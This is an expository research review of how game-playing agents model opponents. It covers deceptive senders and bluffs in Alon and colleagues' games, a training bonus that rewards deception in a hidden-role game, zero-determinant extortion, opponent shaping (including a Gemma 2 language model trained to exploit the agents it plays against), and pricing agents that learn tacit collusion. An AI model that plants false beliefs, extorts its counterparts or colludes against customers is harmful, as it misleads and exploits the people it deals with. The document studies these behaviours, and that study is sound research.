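Alon and colleagues show a case where the errors are expensive. In each of the 12 rounds of an iterated ultimatum game, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in multiples of a tenth. They split the money as offered if the receiver accepts, and neither gets anything if it refuses.

The receiver is at DoM(0) and expects a sender that models nobody. It considers three possibilities:

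- A random sender makes every offer with equal probability, whatever the receiver does.
- A sender with a threshold of 0.1 gains only from what it keeps above a tenth. It opens near zero, raises its offer after a refusal, and repeats an offer that the receiver has accepted.
- A sender with a threshold of 0.5 behaves in the same way, but gains only from what it keeps above half.

The receiver does best against a threshold sender by refusing early offers to push later ones up. It should accept every offer from a random sender, because refusing forfeits the money without affecting later offers.

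The actual sender is at DoM(1). It has a threshold, but it poses as a random sender by simulating how the receiver will interpret each offer. It opens with a relatively high offer and then makes much lower ones, which the receiver accepts.

A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose the sender opens with an offer of one half. A random sender does so with probability 1/11, or about 9%. Threshold senders open that high only about 0.4% of the time, if their choices are as noisy as the receiver's. A receiver that initially considered all three possibilities equally likely would now be about 91% sure that the sender was random.

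The low offers that follow don't correct the mistake. A threshold sender would have repeated an accepted offer or raised a refused one, so a sudden cut fits neither threshold. A random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other particular sequence.

On average, a deceptive sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. The receiver did not change its behaviour in either case.

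The sender needed only a first-order model to plant this false belief. It represents what the receiver believes about how the sender makes offers. It doesn't need to represent what the receiver believes about the sender's beliefs, because the receiver doesn't think senders have any that matter. As in the bargaining game, the sender can calculate the receiver's belief from public offers. The simulation makes this easy by giving the sender an accurate model of the receiver's starting assumptions and noise level, which a real deceiver would have to estimate.

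Alon and colleagues divide the sender's motive into the immediate and gradual effects of its offers. The generous opening costs the sender money immediately. The gradual effect is that an offer changes the receiver's belief, which changes the receiver's policy, which changes what the sender can earn later. They call a policy deceptive if it makes the victim believe for some rounds that a false type is more likely than the true one, leaves the victim with less than it expected, and earns the deceiver at least as much as any other policy would.

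*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the same chain to train an agent to influence its opponent's beliefs. It also bounds how much the agent loses if its second-order model is only approximate.

A sender could also learn this deception without modelling beliefs. In what Alon and colleagues call "black-box" manipulation, the deceiver learns from repeated play how a victim responds to different inputs. This typically works only if the victim doesn't adapt.

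### Reading through a bluff

The second order becomes useful when the victim can suspect a trick. Alon and colleagues demonstrate this with a game that has two possible payoff tables. Chance picks one of them, and it stays in force for 12 rounds. In each round, one player picks a row and the other a column, and each then sees the other's choice. The entries are what the row player wins and the column player loses:

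| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which game they are playing, but the column player never does. Neither learns its winnings until the end, so the column player can infer the game only from the row player's moves.

Suppose the two players are in game 1 and the row player knows it. A DoM(−1) row player assumes that the column player chooses at random. On that assumption, the top row is worth 2 on average and the bottom row two-thirds, so the row player plays top. A DoM(0) column player recognises this pattern, infers that they are in game 1 and plays middle, and both players get zero.

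A DoM(1) row player anticipates the inference and opens with bottom, as an honest player would in game 2. The DoM(0) column player concludes that they are in game 2 and plays left. That move would lose it nothing in game 2, but they are in game 1, where it loses 4 points. The gap between the players' rewards averaged 7 points, close to the single-round maximum of 8. The row player again needed only a first-order model, this time to hide what it knows.

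A DoM(2) column player has a second-order model, in which the row player is trying to influence its beliefs. It therefore interprets bottom as a bluff, infers that they are in game 1 and plays right, so it gains 2 and the row player loses 2. The row player has no hypothesis that explains these choices, so it dismisses them as noise and continues to act as if its bluff had worked.

This reading depends on the row player bluffing. If an honest row player plays top in game 1, a DoM(2) column player that always expects a bluff will infer game 2 and play right. According to the payoff table, it then loses 2 per round, while a simpler DoM(0) player would break even.

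Related simulations show that suspicion can both help and harm an agent. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studies buyers who distort their choices to hide what they want from a seller. Suspicious sellers learn to reinterpret these signals or ignore them. But *Between prudence and paranoia* (Alon et al., 2023) reports that agents with very deep theory of mind show paranoia-like behavior when they play the ultimatum game with random partners. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* similarly finds that overly cautious agents wrongly suspect sincere partners of trickery and do worse as a result.

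### When an action gives a player away

The deceivers in both games can infer their victims' beliefs from moves that everyone has seen. This inference is harder when the meaning of an action depends on what others know about the player's own observations. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built such a game, Rescue the General, in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*.

Its main scenario has four blue soldiers, one green and one red. The blue soldiers have to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes more than one of them. The red soldier has to find and shoot the general, while the green one harvests trees. Each soldier sees only a few tiles around it. Blue and green soldiers can't see which side anyone is on, so they have to guess from how the others move and shoot.

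Suppose the red soldier fires east, towards the general, while a blue soldier is watching. If the blue soldier knows that the red soldier can see the general, the shot reveals where the general is. If she thinks he can't see that far, she may think the shot was a stray. To decide whether to fire, he has to consider what she believes he has seen, which requires a second-order model. The bidder in the auction example faces the same problem when she considers whether her rival knows about the appraisal.

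Aitchison and colleagues use this idea to reward deception during training. They estimate how much an action would change an observer's belief in the agent's true role:

```
ρ = probability of the action for the agent's true role
    ÷ average probability of the action over all roles,
      weighted by how likely the observer thinks each role is

bonus = −log ρ
```

These probabilities depend on what the agent thinks the observer thinks it has seen. Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 20% chance that a red soldier is red. If she knows that he sees the general, she might expect a red soldier to fire half the time and anyone else to fire 5% of the time. If he fires, ρ is 0.5 ÷ 0.14, or about 3.6, so her suspicion rises to 71% and he incurs a penalty. If she thinks he has seen nothing, she expects every role to fire equally rarely, so ρ is 1 and there is no penalty. An action more typical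 of other roles makes ρ less than 1 and earns a bonus.

The researchers stopped at second-order modelling because de Weerd and colleagues had found little benefit in going deeper. They trained four sets of agents with this bonus for red and four without it. Blue soldiers assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles when facing deceptive red soldiers, compared with 0.707 when facing ordinary ones. Guessing from the number of soldiers on each side would score 0.659, so the researchers conclude that deception left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. That conclusion is uncertain because the margins of error are 0.08 and 0.07, and both ranges include 0.659.

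The effect on the score was small. Red's average rose from −8.71 to −7.21, and only at the end of training, on a scale where losing is −10 and winning is 10. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy but eventually did as well as before.

The trained red soldier doesn't calculate ρ when it plays. The part of the network that predicts other agents' beliefs only supplies the training bonus, and the researchers remove it afterwards. The soldier acts on its own observations, using a policy that the second-order calculation helped to shape. Red soldiers trained without the bonus did not learn to deceive, which suggests the calculation mattered. However, green soldiers became increasingly deceptive without any bonus. The researchers suspect that red's imitation of green made blue hostile to both, so green had to hide its identity to survive.

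### A defence that does not require understanding the trick

A victim that can't represent its deceiver can still notice that something is wrong. Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so the best of several poor hypotheses can end up with nearly all the probability. Alon and colleagues therefore add two tests that check each hypothesis separately.

The first test checks whether the opponent's actions are typical of the supposed type. In the ultimatum game, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers from that type and compresses them with gzip, a standard file-compression program. It then checks whether the real sequence compresses to an unusual degree, as a long run of identical offers would. The second test checks whether the receiver's total reward is within the range that the type would normally produce.

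A rough calculation shows why the second test can catch the false random sender. Twelve offers from a genuine random sender add up to about 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. An opening offer of 0.5 followed by eleven offers of 0.1 adds up to only 1.6, which is four standard deviations below that average. A genuine random sender is as likely to produce this exact sequence as any other, but it very rarely produces a total this low.

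If an opponent fails either test for a given type, the agent permanently rules out that type. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses all further offers. This is a trigger strategy, in which an agent cooperates until it detects a deviation and then punishes. In the row/column game, it chooses the row with the best worst-case result.

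With one pair of settings, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. The receiver isn't necessarily better off, because refusing offers costs both players money. Against the sender with a threshold of 0.1, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with no defence.

The victim does better in the row/column game. A DoM(1) row player with the defence detects that a DoM(2) column player isn't behaving like a DoM(0) one. In game 1, it then stops bluffing and plays top, because the worst result for top is 0, compared with −2 for bottom. The column player switches to middle, and both get zero. Without the defence, the row player loses 2 per round.

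Strict settings caused false alarms by flagging genuine random senders as impostors. The receiver then refused money from a harmless partner that could not respond to punishment anyway. No single setting worked best against the random sender and both deceptive ones. Unless a designer adjusts the reward test, earning more than expected also triggers it, so an unusually generous partner could set it off.

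An agent with a deeper theory of mind can plan around the defence, so Alon and colleagues let the deceptive sender know exactly how it worked. The sender with a threshold of 0.1 still posed as random, but to pass the tests it had to vary its offers and give away more. When this stopped being profitable, it made offers that triggered the alarm and ended the cooperation. The sender with a threshold of 0.5 tried to pass the tests only when they were lax, because strict ones would have forced it to make offers at a loss.

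The defence therefore makes deception less rewarding but does not prevent it. It deters only opponents that can anticipate the punishment, and those opponents can also plan around it. A victim could respond to an alarm by modelling its opponent more deeply, but Alon and colleagues warn that this could start an arms race that uses a lot of resources.

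## Can an agent exploit others by modelling only what they do?

The deceivers in the ultimatum game and the row/column game worked out what their victims believed before choosing a move. Other exploiters use only a record of their opponent's moves. The simplest count how often an opponent has played each move and play the best reply to those frequencies, a method called fictitious play.

### Counting an opponent's moves

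Suppose an opponent has played rock ten times, and paper and scissors five times each, in twenty rounds of rock-paper-scissors. An agent that played paper every time would have won ten rounds and lost five, for a profit of 5. The agent doesn't need to know why the opponent favours rock, and it keeps winning as long as the opponent does so.

With a first-order model, she can start beating him, as de Weerd and colleagues' first-order agents beat zero-order ones. The counts are public, so she can tell that he expects rock and will play paper, and she plays scissors. After three rounds, his totals favour playing rock instead, so she switches to paper. He loses at least five of the next six rounds, which wipes out his profit.

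A best reply can also risk a large loss for a very small gain. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one whenever either player chooses scissors. The safe strategy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. If an opponent instead plays rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%, always choosing paper is a best reply, but it gains only 0.0001 points a round on average. It loses two points a round if the opponent anticipates it and switches to scissors.

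### An extorter with a one-round memory

An agent can exploit an opponent without keeping a long record of what it does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found fixed rules that exploit an adapting opponent using only the outcome of the previous round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the repeated game, a player can base her choice on earlier rounds. A rule that remembers only the previous round consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

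Suppose she wants to exceed the 1 point for mutual defection by three times as much as he does. She can do this by tying the change in her behaviour to the two payoffs. In the table, the change is her new probability of cooperating minus her last move, counted as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected. This change equals the fourth column divided by 26.

| Last round (her move, his move) | Her payoff − 1 | His payoff − 1 | Hers − 3 × his | Change | New probability of cooperating |
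|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The divisor only has to be large enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1, and anything from 13 upwards would do.

Press and Dyson proved with determinants that such rules work, hence their name, "zero-determinant strategies". Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a shorter proof. Averaging the table's changes over all rounds gives:

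```
average change = (1/26) × [(her average payoff − 1) − 3 × (his average payoff − 1)]
```

Her probability of cooperating never leaves the range from 0 to 1, so the changes over a whole game can't add up to more than 1 in either direction. In a long game, the average change per round therefore shrinks to zero, and the bracket has to shrink with it:

```
her average payoff − 1 = 3 × (his average payoff − 1)
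```

The proof makes no assumption about how he plays. He can affect the size of the two surpluses, but not their ratio.

If he always cooperates, she switches from cooperation to defection with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so she cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. She averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or 3.73, and he averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or 1.91. If he always defects, they soon both defect, and from then on she never cooperates and each gets 1 point a round. Compared with always defecting, his cooperation earns him 0.91 more points a round and earns her 2.73 more.

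With a factor of 5 instead of 3, the best scores are 3.94 for her and 1.59 for him. As the factor grows without limit, her score approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1, which leaves him no reason to cooperate. With a factor of 1, both can get 3, and one of the rules with this factor is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A longer memory doesn't help him escape, because Press and Dyson show that for any long-memory strategy he might use, some strategy that remembers only the last round would have given her the same score.

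She could also fix his score. If she cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after the four outcomes, he averages exactly 2 whatever he does. Similar rules can set his score anywhere between 1 and 3, though she can't fix her own this way. Press and Dyson suggest that she could slowly switch between such rules to reward him for any feature of his last 1,000 moves, and so guide how he develops.

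The extorter has no model of her opponent while she plays, not even a zero-order one. Her rule relies on the general assumption that he will drift towards whatever earns him more. Press and Dyson simulated this with an extortion factor of 5 and an opponent who improved his strategy in small steps. In all ten runs they show, he ended up giving her the maximum score. They did not prove that this always happens, and in some prisoner's dilemmas his first steps towards cooperation would lower his score.

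### Extorters among their own kind

Press and Dyson call this kind of opponent "evolutionary". Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. They pointed out that only a population evolves, while a single player adapts. When a strategy succeeds in a population, more players adopt it, so they meet others using the same strategy more often. If two extorters meet and each insists on the larger surplus, both get none.

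An extorter can thus beat every partner and still do badly overall. In the same discussion, Dyson pointed to a tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin in which an extortionate strategy won many of its pairings but had a low total score, while a generous one won few but had a high total. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, then studied generous strategies in evolving populations. These strategies also enforce a fixed relation between the two players' scores, but relative to the payoff for mutual cooperation. Either both players get that payoff, or the generous player falls further short of it than her partner. In simulations with 100 players, populations that started with extortion moved to generosity. Except when very small, populations free to adopt any strategy based only on the previous round spent over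 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than chance would predict.

Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion can still be temporarily useful. Extorters do as well as unconditional defectors when the two meet, so extorters can replace defectors by chance. Once defectors are rare, a more cooperative strategy called win-stay-lose-shift can take over. This strategy repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

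Extortion can last if extorters and victims belong to separate populations, because then extorters never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts that live on them. When the symbionts adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts later learned to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The slow-learning zero-order agents in de Weerd and colleagues' bargaining game got the larger share for much the same reason, since their partners adapted and they did not.

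Neither study included players that infer what others think. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) adds one that estimates other players' preferences, beliefs and strategies from what they do. This player outcompetes existing fixed-rule strategies in an evolutionary contest and sustains cooperation across more environments and noise levels. The paper tests it in the prisoner's dilemma and in a setting where no two games are the same. A guess about what someone wants can carry over to a new game, unlike a rule written for the four outcomes of one game.

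### Refusing the ultimatum

Press and Dyson make an exception for a victim with a theory of mind, by which they mean one who believes the extorter has her own strategy and can change it in response to what he does. Such a victim can refuse to cooperate. He loses up to 0.91 points a round by refusing, but she loses three times as much, so she may lower her demand. The repeated prisoner's dilemma then becomes an ultimatum game in which her demand is the offer. If her strategy is fixed, his refusal only hurts them both.

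To put this pressure on the extorter, he only has to predict that she wants points and will respond to losing them. He doesn't need to represent her beliefs, let alone her beliefs about his. A player that keeps refusing unfair terms could put the same pressure on her without attributing anything to her, and *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies as an answer to extortion. The extorter has more use for a model of beliefs. She gains if he believes that she can't relent, so she has a reason to find out whether he does, and to persuade him if he doesn't.

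People do resist extortion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) matched participants with either an extorter or a generous partner. The extorters outscored every person they faced, but scored less than the generous partners did, because people held back from full cooperation with them. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, used long games in which people knew they were playing a computer. After some learning, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extorters averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may resist in the hope of changing an opponent's mind, and see no point in doing so with a machine. But a long game also gives them more time to learn that cooperating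 raises their own score, so the result doesn't show that beliefs about the opponent made the difference.

If both players know about these rules, neither has to accept being exploited. In the Edge discussion, Press describes a treaty in which each player sets the other's score to 3 and lowers it for a while if the other cheats. Players gain nothing by cheating, because neither controls their own score.

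### Steering how an opponent learns

Press and Dyson derived the extorter's rule by hand. In opponent shaping, an agent learns for itself how to influence another agent's learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. They compare it with a naive learner, which adjusts the parameters of its policy to score more against the opponent's current policy, as if that policy were never going to change. A LOLA agent assumes that the opponent is about to take one such naive step, and tries to maximise its own score after that step. Leaving out the step sizes, it changes its parameters by:

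```
  effect of own parameters on own score
+ effect of the opponent's parameters on own score
  × effect of own parameters on the opponent's next learning step
```

The second part makes the agent favour behaviour that teaches the opponent something useful. Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3.

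| Pair | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA, naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA, LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA, an agent that assumes its opponent uses LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

The naive learner does worse than the LOLA agent that shapes it, but better than it would against another naive learner. Like the extorter's victim, it gets the smaller share of a gain it would otherwise have missed. The agent in the last row nests one learning rule inside another, much as a second-order model nests beliefs, but it gains nothing from the extra layer.

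In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, naive learners drifted into nearly fixed choices that were easy to exploit. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to choose heads half the time. An agent that counts its opponent's moves to exploit a habit is exposed to the opponent's next adjustment, and Foerster and colleagues suggest that LOLA agents anticipate this.

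LOLA needs a lot of information. The basic version reads the opponent's parameters directly and assumes that the opponent learns naively, without trying to shape how LOLA learns. A variant estimates the parameters from the opponent's actions, but doesn't work as well. In a game where two agents collect coloured coins and harm each other by taking the other's colour, agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time with the true parameters and about 60% with estimates. *COLA* (2022) points out that the assumption of naive learning is inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, since each is trying to shape the other.

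Later methods learned to shape opponents by trial and error. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS, treats a series of games as one longer game, in which the opponent updates its policy between episodes and the shaper tries to maximise its total score. SHAPER does the same with a single network whose memory persists from one episode to the next. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) explains why this works. As long as the other agents' learning algorithms stay the same, the shaper can treat those agents as part of an environment whose rules don't change, and use ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning.

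Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied this approach to a small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. The shaper played five episodes of 20 rounds and updated its parameters only after all five, while the opponent updated after each one. The shaper saw the last pair of moves and a tally of earlier ones, such as how often both had cooperated. From this alone, it learned to steer opponents into outcomes it could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken, a game in which the player who refuses to swerve wins unless both refuse. In games that reward coordination, such as Stag Hunt, shaping raised the joint payoff instead.

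An agent can learn to extort an opponent that adapts without updating its parameters. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents against a varied pool of simple opponents until they could adapt to a new one within a single episode. This adaptability made them vulnerable, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to extort it. When two of these extorters trained against each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation. Two of Press and Dyson's extorters would end up defecting forever, because neither adapts to the other.

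Another method, Advantage Alignment, replaces the prediction of a learning step with a simpler calculation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes an agent that gives extra credit to actions that benefit the others after a period when it has done better than expected, and to actions that harm them after a period when it has done worse. This resembles reciprocity, and it requires the agent to estimate how good each action is for the others.

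| Method | What it uses about the opponent | What it assumes about the opponent's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Last move and payoffs | It drifts towards higher scores |
| LOLA | Parameters and payoffs | One naive step of a given size |
| LOLA with opponent modelling | Actions and payoffs | One naive step of a given size |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | How its play changes between episodes | The learning algorithm stays the same |
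| Language-model shaper | Last move and a tally of past moves | The learning algorithm stays the same |
| In-context extorter | Moves within an episode | It adapts within the episode |
| Advantage Alignment | How good each action is for it | It moves towards actions it values |

None of these methods represents what the opponent knows. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) compares shaping methods by the learning rule they assume and by whether they receive the opponent's actions, policy and payoffs, but it has no category for the opponent's beliefs. LOLA comes closest to modelling beliefs, but it predicts the change in an opponent's behaviour directly, whereas the deceptive sender in the ultimatum game first works out a change in belief. LOLA's shortcut is easiest in games like these, where little or nothing is hidden from either player except how the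 other will respond.

### Does a bluffing program model its opponent's beliefs?

In poker, each player's cards are private, and a bluff works only if the opponent might draw the wrong conclusion from it. A program that plays poker well therefore seems to need a model of what its opponent believes.

In a game with a jack, a queen and a king, two players each put in one chip and get one card, and the first can bet another chip. Suppose she always bets with the king, never with the queen, and one time in three with the jack. An observer who knows this policy and sees her bet will think she has the king with 75% probability and the jack with 25%. An opponent with the queen has to pay one chip for a chance to win three, which is worth 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, so he does equally well by calling or folding. If she bet with every jack, he would gain a chip on average by calling. If she never bluffed,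 he would always fold the queen and her king would win less. To decide how often to bluff, she has to consider what the observer would infer about every card she might hold, including those she doesn't.

Brown and colleagues built a program called ReBeL around this inference. They explain it with a game in which only a referee sees each player's card. On each turn, a player announces how likely she would be to fold, call or raise with each of the 52 possible cards. The referee looks at her real card and picks an action using the probabilities she announced for it. Both players hear the announcement and see the action, so both can use Bayes' rule to compute the same probabilities for both players' cards. If the players' policies are common knowledge, this game is strategically identical to the ordinary one, yet it contains no private information.

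The public events and these probabilities together make up a public belief state. In the referee's game, this state contains 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. ReBeL learns the value of such states by playing against itself, and searches through them much as the program AlphaZero searches through chess positions. The probabilities are necessary because the value of a bet depends on how often the player would have made the same bet with other cards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a network given only the public history as evaluating "a position whose value is not well defined".

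ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, without using a model of him. Over 7,500 hands, it won an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), with a standard deviation of 0.069. Its training assumes that the players know each other's policies, but ReBeL has no access to a real opponent's policy. During play, it therefore picks a random step of its own search and acts as if both players were following the policies from that step. Brown and colleagues prove that this comes close to an equilibrium strategy in two-player zero-sum games, one that no opponent can beat on average. ReBeL profits from opponents' mistakes but doesn't search for their particular weaknesses, so by the definition used here it is playing safely and not exploiting them.

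Whether this counts as second-order modelling depends on what a model must represent. A public belief state assigns probabilities to what each player has observed, so it describes what an observer should believe about a player's knowledge. Because the policies are common knowledge, it also describes what each player should believe the other believes about those observations, and so on at every level. But ReBeL computes these beliefs from the public record and a set of policies, just as the second-order agents in rock-paper-scissors computed their nested tables from past moves. It doesn't separately represent what a particular opponent thinks, and it can't represent a player who has misjudged how often ReBeL bluffs.

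In the auction example, if the rules gave B a known chance of seeing A leave the appraiser's office, a public belief state would include the probability that he had seen her, and A could plan around it. The state would also have to cover the possibility that A had noticed B in the corridor, which would be her private observation. If the rules left out the corridor, the state would contain nothing about it, but an agent that reasons about what people can see might still work out what B knows.

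ReBeL also becomes impractical when players share little information, because its state has to cover everything each player might have seen. Brown and colleagues give the example of Recon Chess, in which players can't see their opponent's pieces and have to scout for them. Almost nothing in that game is common knowledge, so there are too many possibilities for ReBeL to handle.

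## Can agents collude by responding only to what rivals do?

Press and Dyson's extorter takes the larger share of the gains from cooperation while remembering only the last round. One round of memory is also enough for two sellers to share such gains at their customers' expense, as long as each can see the other's past prices. In the same prisoner's dilemma, a high price now counts as cooperation and a low price as defection. Two high prices earn each seller 3 points, two low prices earn each 1, and a seller who cuts its price alone earns 5.

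### What a trigger strategy has to remember

The harshest trigger strategy, known as grim trigger, charges the high price until either seller charges the low one, and then charges the low price forever. Whether this deters a rival from cutting its price depends on how much the rival cares about later rounds. Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the value today of a point earned next round. Against grim trigger, a seller's choices are worth:

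```
keep the high price:    3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ...  =  3 / (1 − δ)
cut the price now:      5 +  δ +  δ² + ...  =  5 + δ / (1 − δ)
```

Keeping the high price is at least as good as cutting it if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. With δ = 0.6, keeping the high price is worth 7.5 points and cutting it is worth 6.5. With δ = 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and cutting it is worth about 5.7. The threat is credible because a seller whose rival always charges the low price earns 1 a round by matching it and nothing by staying high.

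Shorter punishments deter only more patient sellers. A seller that cuts its price gains 2 points immediately, then loses 2 points in each round of punishment. One round therefore never deters a seller that discounts the future at all. Two rounds deter it if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires a discount factor δ of at least about 0.62.

This proof assumes that each seller correctly expects the other to retaliate. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) describes tacit collusion similarly, saying that once both firms know that both retaliate against price cuts, neither may have a reason to cut. Dorner adds that algorithms may struggle to form correct beliefs about each other, because each may have to work out what the other believes about it.

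A seller already following the strategy needs none of these beliefs. It can charge the high price if both sellers did so last round, and the low price otherwise. After one low price, both sellers charge the low price forever, as grim trigger requires. In Press and Dyson's notation, the rule cooperates with probabilities 1, 0, 0 and 0 after the four possible outcomes. It contains no model of the rival, not even a zero-order one. The rival doesn't have to understand the threat either, if it has learned from experience that price cuts lower profits.

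Knowing a rival's strategy matters more when collusion begins. If one seller adopts grim trigger and the other doesn't realise it, the first experimental price cut ends their cooperation for good. Human sellers can avoid this by agreeing on a rule, but antitrust law prohibits such agreements. Economists therefore wanted to know whether pricing programs could find a rule like this without any agreement.

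### How a pricing program learns from its rival's prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sold similar products and set prices simultaneously in each period. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning.

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. In this experiment, a situation was the pair of prices the firms had charged in the previous period. There were 15 possible prices, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. A cell estimates the total discounted profit from charging a given price in a given situation and choosing the best-looking prices afterwards. After each period, the agent updates the cell it has just used:

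```
new value = (1 − α) × old value
          + α × (profit this period + δ × highest value in the new row)
```

The main experiment used a learning rate α of 0.15 and a discount factor δ of 0.95. Suppose both firms are charging a high price that earns each of them 0.32 a period, so keeping it is worth 0.32 ÷ 0.05 = 6.4. In one firm's table, the value of a price cut is wrongly set at 6.5. The firm tries the cut and earns 0.36, but the highest value in the new row is 6.2, because the rival usually charges a low price after a cut. The value of the cut falls to 0.85 × 6.5 + 0.15 × (0.36 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.46. If the firm kept trying the cut with the same result, this value would fall toward 6.25, and the firm would stop cutting once it dropped below 6.4.

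The agent can learn in this way that a price cut is costly without predicting the rival's next price. The rival's last price only helps identify a row in the table, and the rival's reactions affect the table's values through their effect on profits. Calvano and colleagues did not tell the agents anything about the market or instruct them to collude, and the agents could not communicate. The agents chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. A session ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

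To measure the result, the researchers compared the average profit with two benchmarks. One was the profit in the one-shot competitive equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. The other was the profit the firms would earn if they set prices jointly, as a monopolist would:

```
profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit)
              ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)
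```

A profit gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion. In this market, a firm earns about 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. The agents' profit gain ranged from 70% to 90% across the learning rates and amounts of experimentation tested. In the main experiment it was 85%, which is a profit of about 0.32 per period. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

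Agents that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish rivals, made only modest gains, as did impatient agents. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, compared with the roughly 12% that firms could get just by rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price. Grim trigger requires a δ of about 0.4 in this market. The agents therefore priced almost competitively when theory predicts that punishment can't sustain high prices.

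### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't show that any mechanism sustains them, so Calvano and colleagues took pairs of agents that had finished learning, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies again. The rival also cut its price, and both prices then returned to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the agent's discounted profits, on average by 3–4%.

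The response was much the same for small cuts as for large ones. When both agents had been charging 1.78 and the researchers lowered one price to 1.74, the rival dropped to about 1.54. The agent whose price they had cut also dropped to about 1.55 in the same period, before it could have seen the retaliation. Calvano and colleagues say that this agent must at least have anticipated the punishment. It only looked up the row for prices of 1.74 and 1.78, though an onlooker might think it had reasoned that its rival knew about the cut and was about to respond.

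Calvano and colleagues' agents learned to restart cooperation after a disturbance, but they never learned grim trigger. The researchers suggest that random experiments would have set it off and trapped both firms in a price war.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and questioned whether the rival's response was a punishment. Their agents charged prices about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, which corresponds to a profit gain of roughly 86%. Forcing one agent to cut its price produced the same fall and recovery. But when they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had already found this. The result weakens the comparison with human cartels, although a rule that punishes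 every departure from an agreed price could also react to increases.

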